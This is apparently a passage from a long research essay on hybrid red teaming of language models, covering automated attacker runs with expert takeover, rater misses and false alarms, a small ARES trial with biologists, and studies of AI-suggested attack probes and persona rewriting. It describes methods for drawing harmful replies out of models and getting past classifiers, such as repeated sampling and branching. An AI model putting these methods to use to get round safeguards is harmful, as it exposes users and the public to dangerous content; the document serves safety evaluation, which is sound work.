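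Newer raters can do well on conversations. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with manual safety judgments on 269 of 300 multi-turn interactions (89.7%). But raters with similar agreement rates can differ widely in how many concerning conversations they miss, which is the error that matters most here. The better rater in the budget would judge 179 of the 200 conversations correctly (89.5%) and the worse one 175 (87.5%), yet the worse one misses three times as many concerning conversations.

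Model raters also err in different directions. The rater in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, caught 95% to 100% of the cases that a person had labelled unsafe, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), model raters recorded far fewer safety events than people did.

For hybrid red teaming, too many flags are usually better than too few. A false alarm takes four minutes of the expert's time, so it takes 11 of them to use up the time of one branch, while a miss means the expert loses a lead. The tool's operator should therefore set the cutoff low. The choice of cutoff can make a large difference. With one rater that scored replies from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues counted 4.6% as successful attacks at a cutoff of 3, but only 1.3% at a cutoff of 5.

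A rater's misses are more harmful when they are concentrated in one subject. On one of the two models Wan and colleagues tested, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. If the pharmacy's rater were equally poor at spotting failures involving drug interactions, the pharmacist might find several failures about exaggerated health claims but none about interactions, and wrongly conclude that the assistant handles interactions well.

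In a system like ARES, the rater's errors also affect later probes, because high-scoring conversations shape the next batch. The system doesn't build on a harmful conversation the rater misses, but it may generate many probes from a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a related problem with attack methods that generate many outputs and keep the one a rater scores as most harmful. Some of their apparent success came from harmless outputs that the rater wrongly scored as harmful. The raters in that study did little better than chance when half the outputs were harmful. That was a hard test because people labeled only outputs that another rater had already flagged, which also means the study can't show how many harmful outputs that first rater missed.

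### Checking the low scores

Lawyers face the same problem when software helps them find the relevant documents for a case. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a measure called elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. Reviewers estimate it by reading a sample of the unreviewed documents. Some legal teams chose a sample of 2,399, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

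Reading all 173 unflagged conversations in the budget would take 692 minutes, more than the expert has. Reading a random sample of 18 would take 72 minutes. The sample has a 20% chance of including at least one of the 2 conversations that the better rater missed, and a 48% chance of including at least one of the 6 that the worse rater missed. Finding no missed conversations in the sample is therefore only weak evidence that the rater missed few. Even if the rater had missed 20, the sample would include none of them about 10% of the time.

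Finding a bad answer among the 18 low-scored conversations is much more informative than finding none. It means the rater has probably missed others, and the pharmacy should lower the cutoff or rewrite the criteria before anyone spends hours on branches. Sampling is most useful when the rater is new to a subject or when its list contains suspiciously few kinds of failure. Over ten similar runs, samples of 18 would add up to 180 conversations, enough for a useful estimate.

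A team could also use several raters to estimate how many concerning conversations remain. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) does this for documents, using several models and a formula for estimating population size. A simpler version needs only two raters. Suppose one finds 8 real leads and the other finds 5, with 4 in common. The second rater found half of the first one's leads, so if their errors are independent, its 5 leads should be about half of the total, or about 10. But language models often make the same mistakes, and if the raters miss the same conversations, the estimate will be too low.

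### Searching and making sense

Under the budget, the expert reads the whole list before starting any branches. Research on sensemaking, the work of finding information and building an explanation from it, suggests a different order. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card, 1993) treats this work as a series of steps that take different amounts of time and effort. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card later studied intelligence analysts, who also have far more material than they can read.

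Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, describes two loops in intelligence analysts' work. In the foraging loop, they search for material, filter it, and read and extract what they need. In the sensemaking loop, they build a mental model and revise it until it fits the evidence. They move back and forth between the two, sometimes starting from the data and sometimes from a theory. Rojo's lecture slides, *The Sensemaking Process and Leverage Points for Analyst Technology*, summarise a suggestion by Pirolli and Card to combine a quick, rough assessment of a lot of material with careful work on a little of it. Hybrid red teaming similarly combines a quick look at many automated conversations with careful work on the few that the expert branches or takes over.

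*I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), a study of how people who work with data revisit long AI conversations, draws on this theory and also treats finding and interpreting as a loop. For a red teamer, this means starting a branch before finishing the list, because the branch may change what they look for. Once the pharmacist has seen the assistant treat a "natural" product as safe with any medicine, they can search all 200 conversations for the word "natural", including those with low scores. The search takes a few minutes and could find missed conversations more efficiently than a random sample, but it can't replace the sample because it only works for failures the pharmacist already suspects.

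*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) applied the two loops to testing AI models. Six practitioners at a technology company each had half an hour to find failures in either a question-answering bot or a model that labels text as positive or negative. The software suggested test inputs, so the study doesn't test takeover, but it shows how people use machine-generated material. One participant came to suspect that the labelling model treated explanations of stigmatised situations as negative, and tested this in one subject after another. Participants often found a new kind of failure while exploring an old one. Together they created 27 topic folders, only two of which overlapped.

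This is some reason to think an expert can add something after a takeover. An attacker model can also follow up a weakness, but the participants drew on personal experience and knowledge of the subject. The study had six participants and no comparison group, so its results don't show how much difference this made.

The participants also showed confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Two people who were looking for arithmetic errors didn't save the sums that the bot got right. Others found it hard to decide when to move on from an idea. A time limit on each branch would help with this.

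Branching can help with confirmation bias because it makes comparisons easy. If the pharmacist thinks the word "natural" caused the failure, they can ask the same question without it. They can also go back to the end of turn 1, before the assistant had used the word, and mention the blood pressure tablets there. If the assistant gives the same bad advice both times, the explanation is probably wrong and the problem is wider than the pharmacist thought.

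Whether the expert branches early or late also affects the budget. A branch from the beginning is a manual conversation, so r falls towards q as the expert branches earlier. Late branches suit cases like the magnesium conversation, in which the attacker model dropped a promising lead. An earlier branch is better when the later turns sound artificial, or when several flagged conversations end in the same failure. If eight leads all come from three weaknesses, eight late branches may find only those three. Ten manual conversations with a 30% success rate would find as many if each success exposed a different weakness.

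### When people and AI do better together

The largest body of evidence on combining people and AI comes from work other than red teaming. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

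The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text, showed a gain (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain was not, as it came from only 34 of the 370 results.

Combinations also did better than the stronger of the two alone when that was the human (g = 0.46), and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

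Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same researchers, used AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Across 420 newer papers, human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also measured AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

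In hybrid red teaming, deciding whether a flagged conversation is a real lead is a decision task, and writing the next question is a creation task. The 2024 results would therefore favour the takeover more than the review before it. They also suggest that a specialist who judges leads better than the rater should feel free to overrule it, while a generalist who judges them worse might do better to follow its ranking. This is only an analogy, because in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and none of the results came from branching a conversation.

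Assigning separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, as hybrid red teaming does, may help. Only three of the 106 experiments did this, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger partner. But the researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

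Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer another explanation for the disappointing average. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so something else may explain the difference.

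An expert using ARES gets explanations from the rater but no correct answers to check them against. They can get some feedback by judging each conversation before looking at its score, which also makes it harder to defer to the rater. An expert who reads only flagged conversations can learn about false alarms but not misses, which is another reason to read some low-scored conversations.

The meta-analyses also show a gap in the budget, which compares the hybrid only with manual work. A fair test would include full automation, with the attacker model continuing from the same leads. If each of its attempts had a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts per lead would give a 64% chance of at least one success, higher than the 60% assumed for the expert. Someone would still have to rate and check those attempts. But a takeover is worth the expert's time only if the expert finds failures that repeated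 automated attempts would miss, or judges failures more accurately.

### Planning the ten hours

These considerations suggest dividing the expert's 600 minutes differently. The expert could begin with a 60-minute manual conversation before seeing any automated ones. This would reduce anchoring, a tester's tendency to stay close to the examples the software showed first. Reading the 27 flagged conversations would take 108 minutes, and eight branches would take 360. That leaves 72 minutes for the sample of 18 low-scored conversations. Compared with the original budget, the expert gives up only the two branches that had no real lead.

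Manual work alone is better when real leads are very rare. If 2 of the 200 conversations were concerning, the same rater would flag on average 1.6 of them, along with about 20 false alarms. If the expert used only the real leads, r would have to exceed 6.25q. Leads could easily be this rare with a well-protected target model, and Clarke lists such models among the cases on which Faculty still has to test ARES. Manual work alone is also better for very short sessions, because an expert with two hours would spend 108 minutes reading and have 12 left for questions.

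The other time to work by hand is when the expert can imagine a failure that the rater has no criterion for. A pharmacist who knows that customers confuse two products with similar names can test for that confusion in a few minutes. An automated run would have to produce it by chance, and the rater would then have to recognise it.

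## A direct comparison: seven biologists with and without ARES

The only direct evidence on this kind of hybrid red teaming appears to be a small trial of ARES. Clarke reports that seven biology experts from SecureBio used ARES in one session and OpenWebUI, an ordinary chat interface, in another. The target models were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, two Chinese models from 2025 that anyone can download. Faculty had some experts start with ARES and others with OpenWebUI, so that practice or tiredness wouldn't always favour the same tool.

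### Results

The clearest difference was in the number of conversations. Each ARES run produced 40, and the experts generated hundreds across their sessions. In the chat window, the median was five per session, although some of these conversations reached 50 messages, or 25 turns.

Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all of the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in Willingness, one of the six criteria, which rose significantly on both models.

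Several experts said that ARES elicited more detailed and actionable replies. Manual work was still better for creative questioning and when the context required fine judgement. The experts had mixed feelings about the rater. Its explanations and citations helped them, but Clarke concludes that its scores need to match human judgement more closely.

These results come from a company blog post, and no fuller report seems to exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists news about its grants but nothing on the trial. *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's summary of its year (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), mentions grants from the Forum but not ARES. Clarke's post omits effect sizes, p-values, session lengths and how often anyone branched a conversation.

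That last omission matters most here, because any part of ARES could have caused the difference. The seven experts may have taken over dozens of conversations or none, so the trial doesn't test expert takeover.

### How volume raises the worst score

Clarke attributes the rise in Willingness to experts having more conversations to look at, and so finding more in which the model helped with something hazardous. This is plausible and could also explain the other increases. If people judge a model by the worst conversation they see, a tool that produces more conversations will raise scores even if its questions are no better.

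To see how large this effect could be, suppose that both tools produce conversations whose scores follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected highest score among n conversations is then

μ + eₙσ,

where eₙ depends only on n. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a good approximation:

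eₙ ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

The table below uses the exact values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The third column is based on an illustrative ten-point scale on which conversations score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The last column is based on a yes-or-no measure of failure, with an assumed 1% chance of failure per conversation.

| Conversations | Expected highest score, in standard deviations above the mean | The same on the ten-point scale | Chance of at least one failure |
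|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.7 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 33.1% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 8.1 | 86.6% |

An expert who rated the target model by its worst conversation would score it about 2.4 points higher with 200 conversations than with five, although the average conversation would still score 4. The row for 40 may be closer to what happened. Clarke doesn't say whether each expert generated hundreds of conversations or all seven did together, and if each had started one run of 40, they would have had 280 in total. With 40 conversations each, the expected highest score would still be 1.5 points above the manual one.

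The last column is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt and K is the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to criticise a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

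The assumption that both tools draw from the same distribution favors ARES. An expert's own conversations are probably better than an attacker model's, and the long ones give the target model more chances to fail. But the manual average would have to be much higher, by 1.6 standard deviations, for the worst of five manual conversations to match the worst of 200 automated ones.

Automated conversations in the same run also resemble one another because they share a topic and an attacker model. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the expected highest of 200 would fall from 2.75 to about 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, which is still well above 1.16.

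The expert doesn't have to read every conversation either. Suppose the expert opens only the one that the rater ranks first, and the rater's scores correlate with the expert's judgement at r. That conversation's expected score, by the expert's standards, is r × 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. It matches the worst of five manual conversations once r reaches about 0.42, so even a mediocre rater could produce the effect.

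Experiments with real models show that volume can matter this much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Qwen2.5-7B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one reply to each, and gave at least one harmful reply to 63.9% when they sampled 10,000 replies to each without changing the requests' wording.

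An automated judge scored the replies, and its mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to about 63% of requests. It can't have made errors that often on every model, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%. Still, some of the increase may come from false alarms, and so could some of the highest scores in a large ARES run.

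ARES varies its questions instead of repeating them, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) is a closer parallel. In it, Jones, Tong and colleagues generated 100,000 different requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated how likely each request was to draw out harmful information. The risk from the most effective request grew predictably with the number of requests. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

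A tool that finds more bad cases in the same time is useful, but this advantage comes from the automated run, and a team could have it without any branching. The difference in volume also means that if one target model scores higher in an ARES session than another does in a manual session, that doesn't show the first model is more dangerous.

Faculty could estimate the effect from data it may already have. For each expert, it could draw five automated conversations at random, note the highest score and repeat this many times. If these scores were no higher than those from the manual sessions, volume would probably explain most of the difference. The same people would have to score both sets of conversations, and Faculty would need complete records. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed logs.

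### Why Willingness might rise most

The larger number of conversations might also explain why Willingness gave the most consistent result. Whether a model complies with a request can depend on small differences in wording or on chance, so making more attempts will often produce one that succeeds. Accuracy depends more on the model's knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't cover a laboratory procedure, another 195 conversations are unlikely to produce accurate instructions for it.

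If this is right, the trial's strongest result is for Willingness, the least worrying criterion by itself, because a model that is willing to help may still give wrong answers. The experts' comments about more detailed and actionable replies suggest that ARES found more than a willingness to help. However, Clarke names only Willingness as having risen significantly on both models.

### Who gave the scores

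Clarke's chart compares scores for "model assessment of specific criteria", which could be the experts' scores for the target models or the rater's. If the rater gave the scores, they have the calibration problem Clarke describes. If the experts gave them, the rater's scores on the ARES screen may have influenced their judgment. Sorting by score would also fill the session with bad examples, which could leave the expert with a worse impression of the model than typical conversations justify.

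The experts also knew which tool they were using, and their organisation had helped to develop it. Clarke's post isn't a neutral source either, as it ends by inviting readers to adopt ARES. But Clarke does report the experts' doubts about the rater and their preference for manual work on some tasks, and warns that Faculty still has to make sure the higher scores reflect real risk and not "differences introduced by the evaluation setup itself".

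### What seven people can show

A trial with seven people can reliably detect only a large effect. If Faculty used a paired t-test, which compares each expert's two sessions, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. The criteria that didn't rise significantly may therefore still have risen.

A significant result could also be a fluke. Six criteria and two target models give 12 comparisons. If ARES had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 46%, but the chance that at least one criterion would rise significantly on both models would be only about 0.4%. The comparisons weren't really independent, because the criteria are related and the same experts may have tested both models, so the true chance of a rise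 on both is higher than 0.4%. Even so, the rise in Willingness probably isn't just luck, though its cause is much less clear.

Clarke says the two models were in "parallel experimental lanes" but doesn't say whether every expert tested both. If the experts were split between the models, one model had at most three testers.

Counterbalancing works less well with only seven people, because they can't divide evenly between the two orders. What they learn in one session may also carry over to the next. An expert who used ARES first could reuse its best questions in the chat window, which would make ARES look less helpful than it was. An expert who started in the chat window would already have some practice when they used ARES.

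Session length could matter just as much. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023) estimated that experts collectively need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its capabilities in one field. Faculty's sessions were presumably far shorter, and a short session favours the tool that supplies conversations immediately. With more time, the experts using the chat window might have caught up or run out of ideas.

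### Models with stronger safeguards

The results for Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B may not carry over to strongly safeguarded models, as Clarke acknowledges. If a model refuses almost everything, nearly all of its conversations get the lowest score, and a normal distribution no longer describes the scores well. Suppose only one conversation in 10,000 produces a failure. The chance of finding at least one failure is then 0.05% with five conversations and 2% with 200. ARES would still be about 40 times as likely to find a failure, but a typical session with either tool would find none.

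Expert takeover could be more valuable against a well-protected model if the automated run produced partial successes, such as a refusal that reveals a useful detail, because an expert might recognise the detail and build on it. If the model gave only flat refusals, the expert would have little to branch from. A trial would have to include such a model to find out which kind of reply is more common.

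### A trial that would isolate takeover

A better trial would separate the automated run from the takeover by giving experts the same number of hours under three conditions:

| Condition | What the expert can do |
|---|---|
| Manual only | Write every message in a chat window |
| Automated with review only | Choose topics, start runs and read the conversations, but write no messages to the target model |
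| Automated with review and branching | Do everything in the review-only condition, and also branch conversations and take them over |

Comparing the first two conditions would show what automation adds, and comparing the last two would show what takeover adds. The hours should include time spent setting up runs and reading. In both automated conditions, experts working on the same topic should start with the same set of conversations, so a lucky run can't favour one condition. The review-only group must also be free to start new runs, or it would have nothing to do while the other group was branching conversations.

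Each expert would work under all three conditions, with a different topic each time. There are six possible orders, so the number of experts should be a multiple of six. Twenty-four experts would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two conditions. With seven, the difference would have to be more than twice as large to be detected reliably. The organisers should rotate the topics so that each one appears equally often in every condition.

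At the end of each session, the expert would submit the five conversations they considered most serious. The organisers would remove the rater's scores and any sign of a branch, so that other experts could grade the conversations without knowing which condition they came from. The limit of five would prevent either condition from scoring higher just because its experts submitted more, but a tool that helped them find better examples would still have an advantage. The main result should be the number of distinct serious failures that graders confirm per expert hour, so that five versions of the same weakness count only once. The organisers should publish this choice before the trial begins.

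The blinding won't be perfect, because graders may recognise an attacker model's style. After grading each conversation, they should guess which condition it came from, and the organisers should report how often the guesses were right. It would also help if different people graded a branch and the automated conversation it came from, since the two share a prefix.

The experts could also be compared with the attacker model, without any extra testers. Wherever an expert took over, the attacker model could continue the conversation from the same point 20 times, and the graders could score a sample of these continuations alongside the expert's branch. If the attacker model found the same failures as the expert, branching would still be useful but wouldn't require a person.

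With five-hour sessions, 24 experts would spend 360 hours on testing and submit 360 conversations. Two graders, each spending 15 minutes on every conversation, would need another 180 hours in total. Few organisations have that many biosecurity experts to spare. Running the trial first in a field with more specialists, such as pharmacy, would be easier, but takeover might help less there if an attacker model can more easily find the failures by itself.

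## Controlled studies of AI help for human testers

Researchers have studied a simpler kind of help in more depth, in which software suggests test messages and a person decides what to do with them. The person leads these tests from the beginning and never takes over a conversation between an attacker model and the target model, so the results apply to expert takeover only by analogy. They are still useful because several studies compared work with and without the software, some with far more people than the ARES trial. The studies also show how machine-written material changes what people try and how they judge the replies.

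### Dividing the work in HAAC

The most detailed recent evidence concerns Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), which Park and colleagues built to test a shopping assistant and described in September 2026. They split the work into six activities and chose a level of AI involvement for each. In automated activities, software does the work without a person reviewing each output. In augmented activities, software makes proposals and a person decides. In reserved activities, a person works without AI help.

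| Activity | Level | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a probe | Augmented | Software proposes probes, and the tester sends, edits or ignores them |
| Reading the reply and deciding how to continue | Reserved | The tester does this alone |
| Spotting failures | Augmented | A rater flags possible failures, and the tester confirms or dismisses them |
| Writing the report | Augmented | Software drafts it, and the tester edits and submits it |
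| Grouping the results of many sessions | Automated | Software sorts them by attack strategy, failure type and product |
| Deciding which failures matter | Reserved | Specialists at the company do this |

Park and colleagues based this division on earlier research into how people split up such testing, and on 15 meetings over four months with three online retail practitioners. In ARES, by contrast, the attacker model decides how to continue until the expert takes over.

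### What 71 students found

In February 2026, 71 students in one US university course tested the shopping assistant during class. Most had never done red teaming. Each student had 12 minutes with all of HAAC's AI help and 12 minutes without any, and about half started with the AI help. They chose their own products and tried to find as many failures as they could.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
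|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful probes, all students together | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 51 of 310 (16.5%) |
| Students with at least one success | 9 | 32 |
| Attack strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Product categories tried per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure types targeted per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The rise in the attack success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00045). Thirty students did better with the AI help, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without it. The extra probes explain little of the increase in successes. At the unassisted rate of 4.4%, the 310 assisted probes would have produced about 14 successes, not 51. In the ARES trial, by contrast, the number of conversations alone could account for much of the result.

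The increases in strategies and product categories were also statistically significant, but the increase in failure types was not. Each student searched more widely with AI help, but the class as a whole didn't. Even without help, the students together had tried every strategy and every type of failure. With help, the median number of students who tried each strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. Two biologists at a company can't cover as much between them as a class of 71, so the company might gain more from a tool that widens each person's search.

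However, the count of strategies each student tried probably overstates the software's benefit, because Park and colleagues counted them using the same fixed list that HAAC drew its suggestions from. A student who followed the suggestions would cover more of the list. An original approach that wasn't on it would have counted only as "Other".

The version the students used was also built mainly for single-turn probes, so they had little chance to read a reply and steer the conversation from there, which is the main thing an expert does after a takeover. Park and colleagues later added longer conversations and suggestions for follow-up questions, but didn't repeat the experiment.

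### Who decided that an attack had worked

The students judged whether their own attacks succeeded. To count the successes, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract each student's conclusion from their notes and final report, and told it not to judge the assistant's reply.

In the assisted sessions, however, other software had written much of that text. Students submitted 160 reports in sessions where HAAC offered a draft, 150 of them without edits. The drafting software had received the rater's verdict and explanation, so a verdict could pass from the rater into the draft and then into the success count without the student thinking much about it.

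The students seldom changed the rater's labels either. The rater flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted turns (88.7%). On those turns, the student's category of failure matched the rater's in 96% of cases, and the severity matched in 81%. Only 51 of the 310 turns counted as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the 275 flags, or about four in five, were on turns that didn't count as successes.

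Park and colleagues don't reconcile these figures. Perhaps the students kept the rater's category to describe the probe's aim, without agreeing that the assistant had failed. They seem to have used severity this way even without the rater, since they rated 35 unassisted turns High or Critical although only 11 unassisted attacks succeeded. If so, the 96% agreement overstates how much the students deferred to the rater on the most important question, whether the assistant had failed.

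The success count must have depended on the students' own notes as well as the drafts. If 150 unedited drafts had reported failures as often as the rater flagged them, there would have been about 130 successes. If the unassisted count is right, about 37 of the 51 assisted successes would have to be wrong for the AI help to have made no difference.

The unassisted count may be too low, though. One student said the rater had repeatedly caught safety failures the student would have missed, and students working without it may have overlooked some too. Part of the rise could therefore come from students noticing more failures, which is useful, rather than from asking better questions. The AI help probably did raise the number of real failures found, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge blind in future studies.

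The unedited reports are the clearest sign that students deferred to the AI. Assisted reports had a median length of 52 words, against 16 for unassisted ones, so they would have looked more thorough to later readers. But one student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The students were more independent with the suggested probes. 21 of the 71 used none of them, and another 17 mixed them with their own. Park and colleagues sensibly distinguish software that gives people something to think about from software that gives them a finished judgement to approve.

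### How suggestions anchor a tester

In the assisted sessions, probes written by the software succeeded on 19.1% of turns and those written by students on 12.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.165). More surprisingly, the students' own probes succeeded about three times as often in the assisted sessions as in the unassisted ones (12.9% against 4.4%, p = 0.004).

The students may have learned from the examples. One said the suggestions helped them think systematically about tactics "instead of randomly guessing prompts". But the students also had the rater and the drafted reports for their own probes, so more generous verdicts could have had the same effect. One way to check would be to compare the unassisted sessions of the 36 students who started with AI help with those of the 35 who started without it. If the first group learned from the examples, it should have done better.

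Examples can also cause anchoring, which six students described. After using a few suggestions, one began writing prompts that "followed a similar style". Another wondered whether seeing examples early "might have constrained" their thinking. Feffer and colleagues found higher success rates with examples even when the attackers were AI models, so examples may still increase the number of successes while narrowing the search.

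Whether the suggestions helped or hindered students seems to have depended on what they already had in mind. Twenty-four students said the software had led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined, and ten said their own probes were more creative or effective. One student found the suggestions very helpful when they had no specific ideas and less useful once they had a clear one. Biosecurity experts will usually arrive with ideas, so the students' average gain may be a poor guide to theirs.

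### What practitioners wanted from the results

Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners for about an hour each. All four worked at or with the same online retailer, in jobs such as managing red-teaming rules or assessing reported failures. They tried one or two attacks with the newer version of HAAC, read some of the students' records and explored a dashboard that grouped the results.

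The practitioners wanted to know what had been tested as well as what had failed, and the dashboard helped by including unsuccessful attempts. One practitioner asked who had taken part in the testing and what the broad label "safety" included.

Their priorities differed after that. One would report privacy and fairness problems however rare they were, while another started with the most severe failures. A third started with the largest group of failures and asked whether the cause was the model or a missing filter in the product. They couldn't have made these judgments from a single overall failure rate.

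The practitioners also wanted attacks they could repeat. One asked whether she could replay a successful sequence of messages after a fix, "to reproduce the same conditions". Park and colleagues suggest turning each discovered attack into a regression test, a check that developers rerun whenever they change the system. A tool that saves every branch would already have the messages, but the expert would have to write down the attack's goal and why the reply was a failure.

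The practitioners also distrusted the testing software. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." Another worried that machine-written probes "converge upon averages". They wanted to know when someone had last updated the attack strategies and why the software proposed a particular probe. This matters in practice because if a company replaces its rater between two rounds of testing, the number of failures can change even though the target model hasn't. Four people connected with one retailer can't represent the whole field, but anyone who compares results over time will face this problem.

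### Experienced testers and invented personas

*PersonaTeaming*, from May 2026, observed more experienced people, 11 participants who evaluated or red-teamed generative AI for a living. They thought aloud as they worked through three sessions, always in the same order. They spent about 10 minutes rewriting three test prompts by hand and another 10 using a menu of risk categories and attack styles. For the last 30 minutes, they described personas, and software rewrote the prompts from each persona's point of view. They could edit the results or ask the software for more suggestions.

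All the testers were surprised by some of the prompts that came from their own personas. Several used the suggestions as a starting point for their own ideas, and one compared this to "brainstorming with AI to get ideas for cocktails". Another read a suggestion based on a persona's technical skill, thought of a quite different approach and succeeded with it. These testers responded to suggestions more freely than the students who copied HAAC's style, perhaps because they had more experience.

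Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Participants were more reluctant to push for harmful content when they wrote in the first person, and one said, "I kept pulling back." In hybrid red teaming, an expert who takes over a conversation writes as a user the software invented, which might make it easier to ask uncomfortable questions.

The researchers also found that participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68, 95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.14). These correlations suggest but do not establish that human effort helps most after the software has produced a draft, which would support expert takeover.

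But each edit was probably also another attempt, so people who edited more had more chances to succeed. Working on a new persona also left less time for editing. The counts may also be unreliable. The paper reports that one participant, P03, had no successful attacks, but elsewhere describes a successful attack by P03. With only 11 people, one such error could noticeably change a correlation.

A think-aloud study is good for learning what people notice and how they explain their choices, but it can't show how many failures they would have found without the tool. Here the persona session came last and was three times as long as the manual one, so practice, tiredness and extra time all affect the comparison. The researchers recruited participants through their contacts, and having to talk may have changed how the participants worked. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and fixed order,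 and treat the correlations as hypotheses for a larger study.

A separate, fully automated test had a clearer comparison. An existing attack method succeeded 15.3% of the time on average across six target models, and 22.3% when software also invented a suitable expert persona for each prompt. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the replies. Personas seem to help automated attacks, but nobody measured what a person's own personas or edits would have added.

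### Earlier experiments with suggested tests

Older experiments give stronger evidence that suggestions save time, partly because people other than the tester often checked the results. None involved a conversation with the kind of chatbot that red teamers test today.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors then tried to write injuries it would miss. A tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower the score. The researchers measured how long contractors took to find one example that got past the classifier, and repeated the test on a classifier also trained on earlier attacks.

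| Average time per example (95% confidence interval) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Hardened classifier | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tool cut the time by 35% on the original classifier and by 41% on the hardened one, so it was still useful when failures became harder to find. That is encouraging for testing well-protected models. However, the contractors could see how each changed word affected the classifier's score, while a tester talking to a chatbot gets much vaguer feedback.

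The contractors' examples tended to be borderline, especially against the more robust classifiers. The researchers found more serious failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. Counting failures would not capture this difference in severity. The difference also suggests that an expert could get more out of a hybrid tool than a student or crowdworker would.

Ziegler and colleagues' data also show why testers shouldn't be the only judges of their own success. Contractors were supposed to submit an example only if they believed it described an injury. In the main experiment, other contractors checked 1,584 examples written with the tool and agreed that 84% of them did. For 1,492 training examples from an earlier round without the tool, the figure was 46%. A similar check might have rejected some of the successes that HAAC's students counted.

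*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that automates more of the search. A language model writes dozens of test inputs, the software tries them on the target model, and the user sees those most likely to reveal a failure. The user keeps the valid ones, and the language model uses them as examples for the next batch. One user tested a model that labels text as positive or negative. The model correctly labeled "This is not good" as negative, but within a few rounds AdaTest produced "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model labeled positive with 94% confidence.

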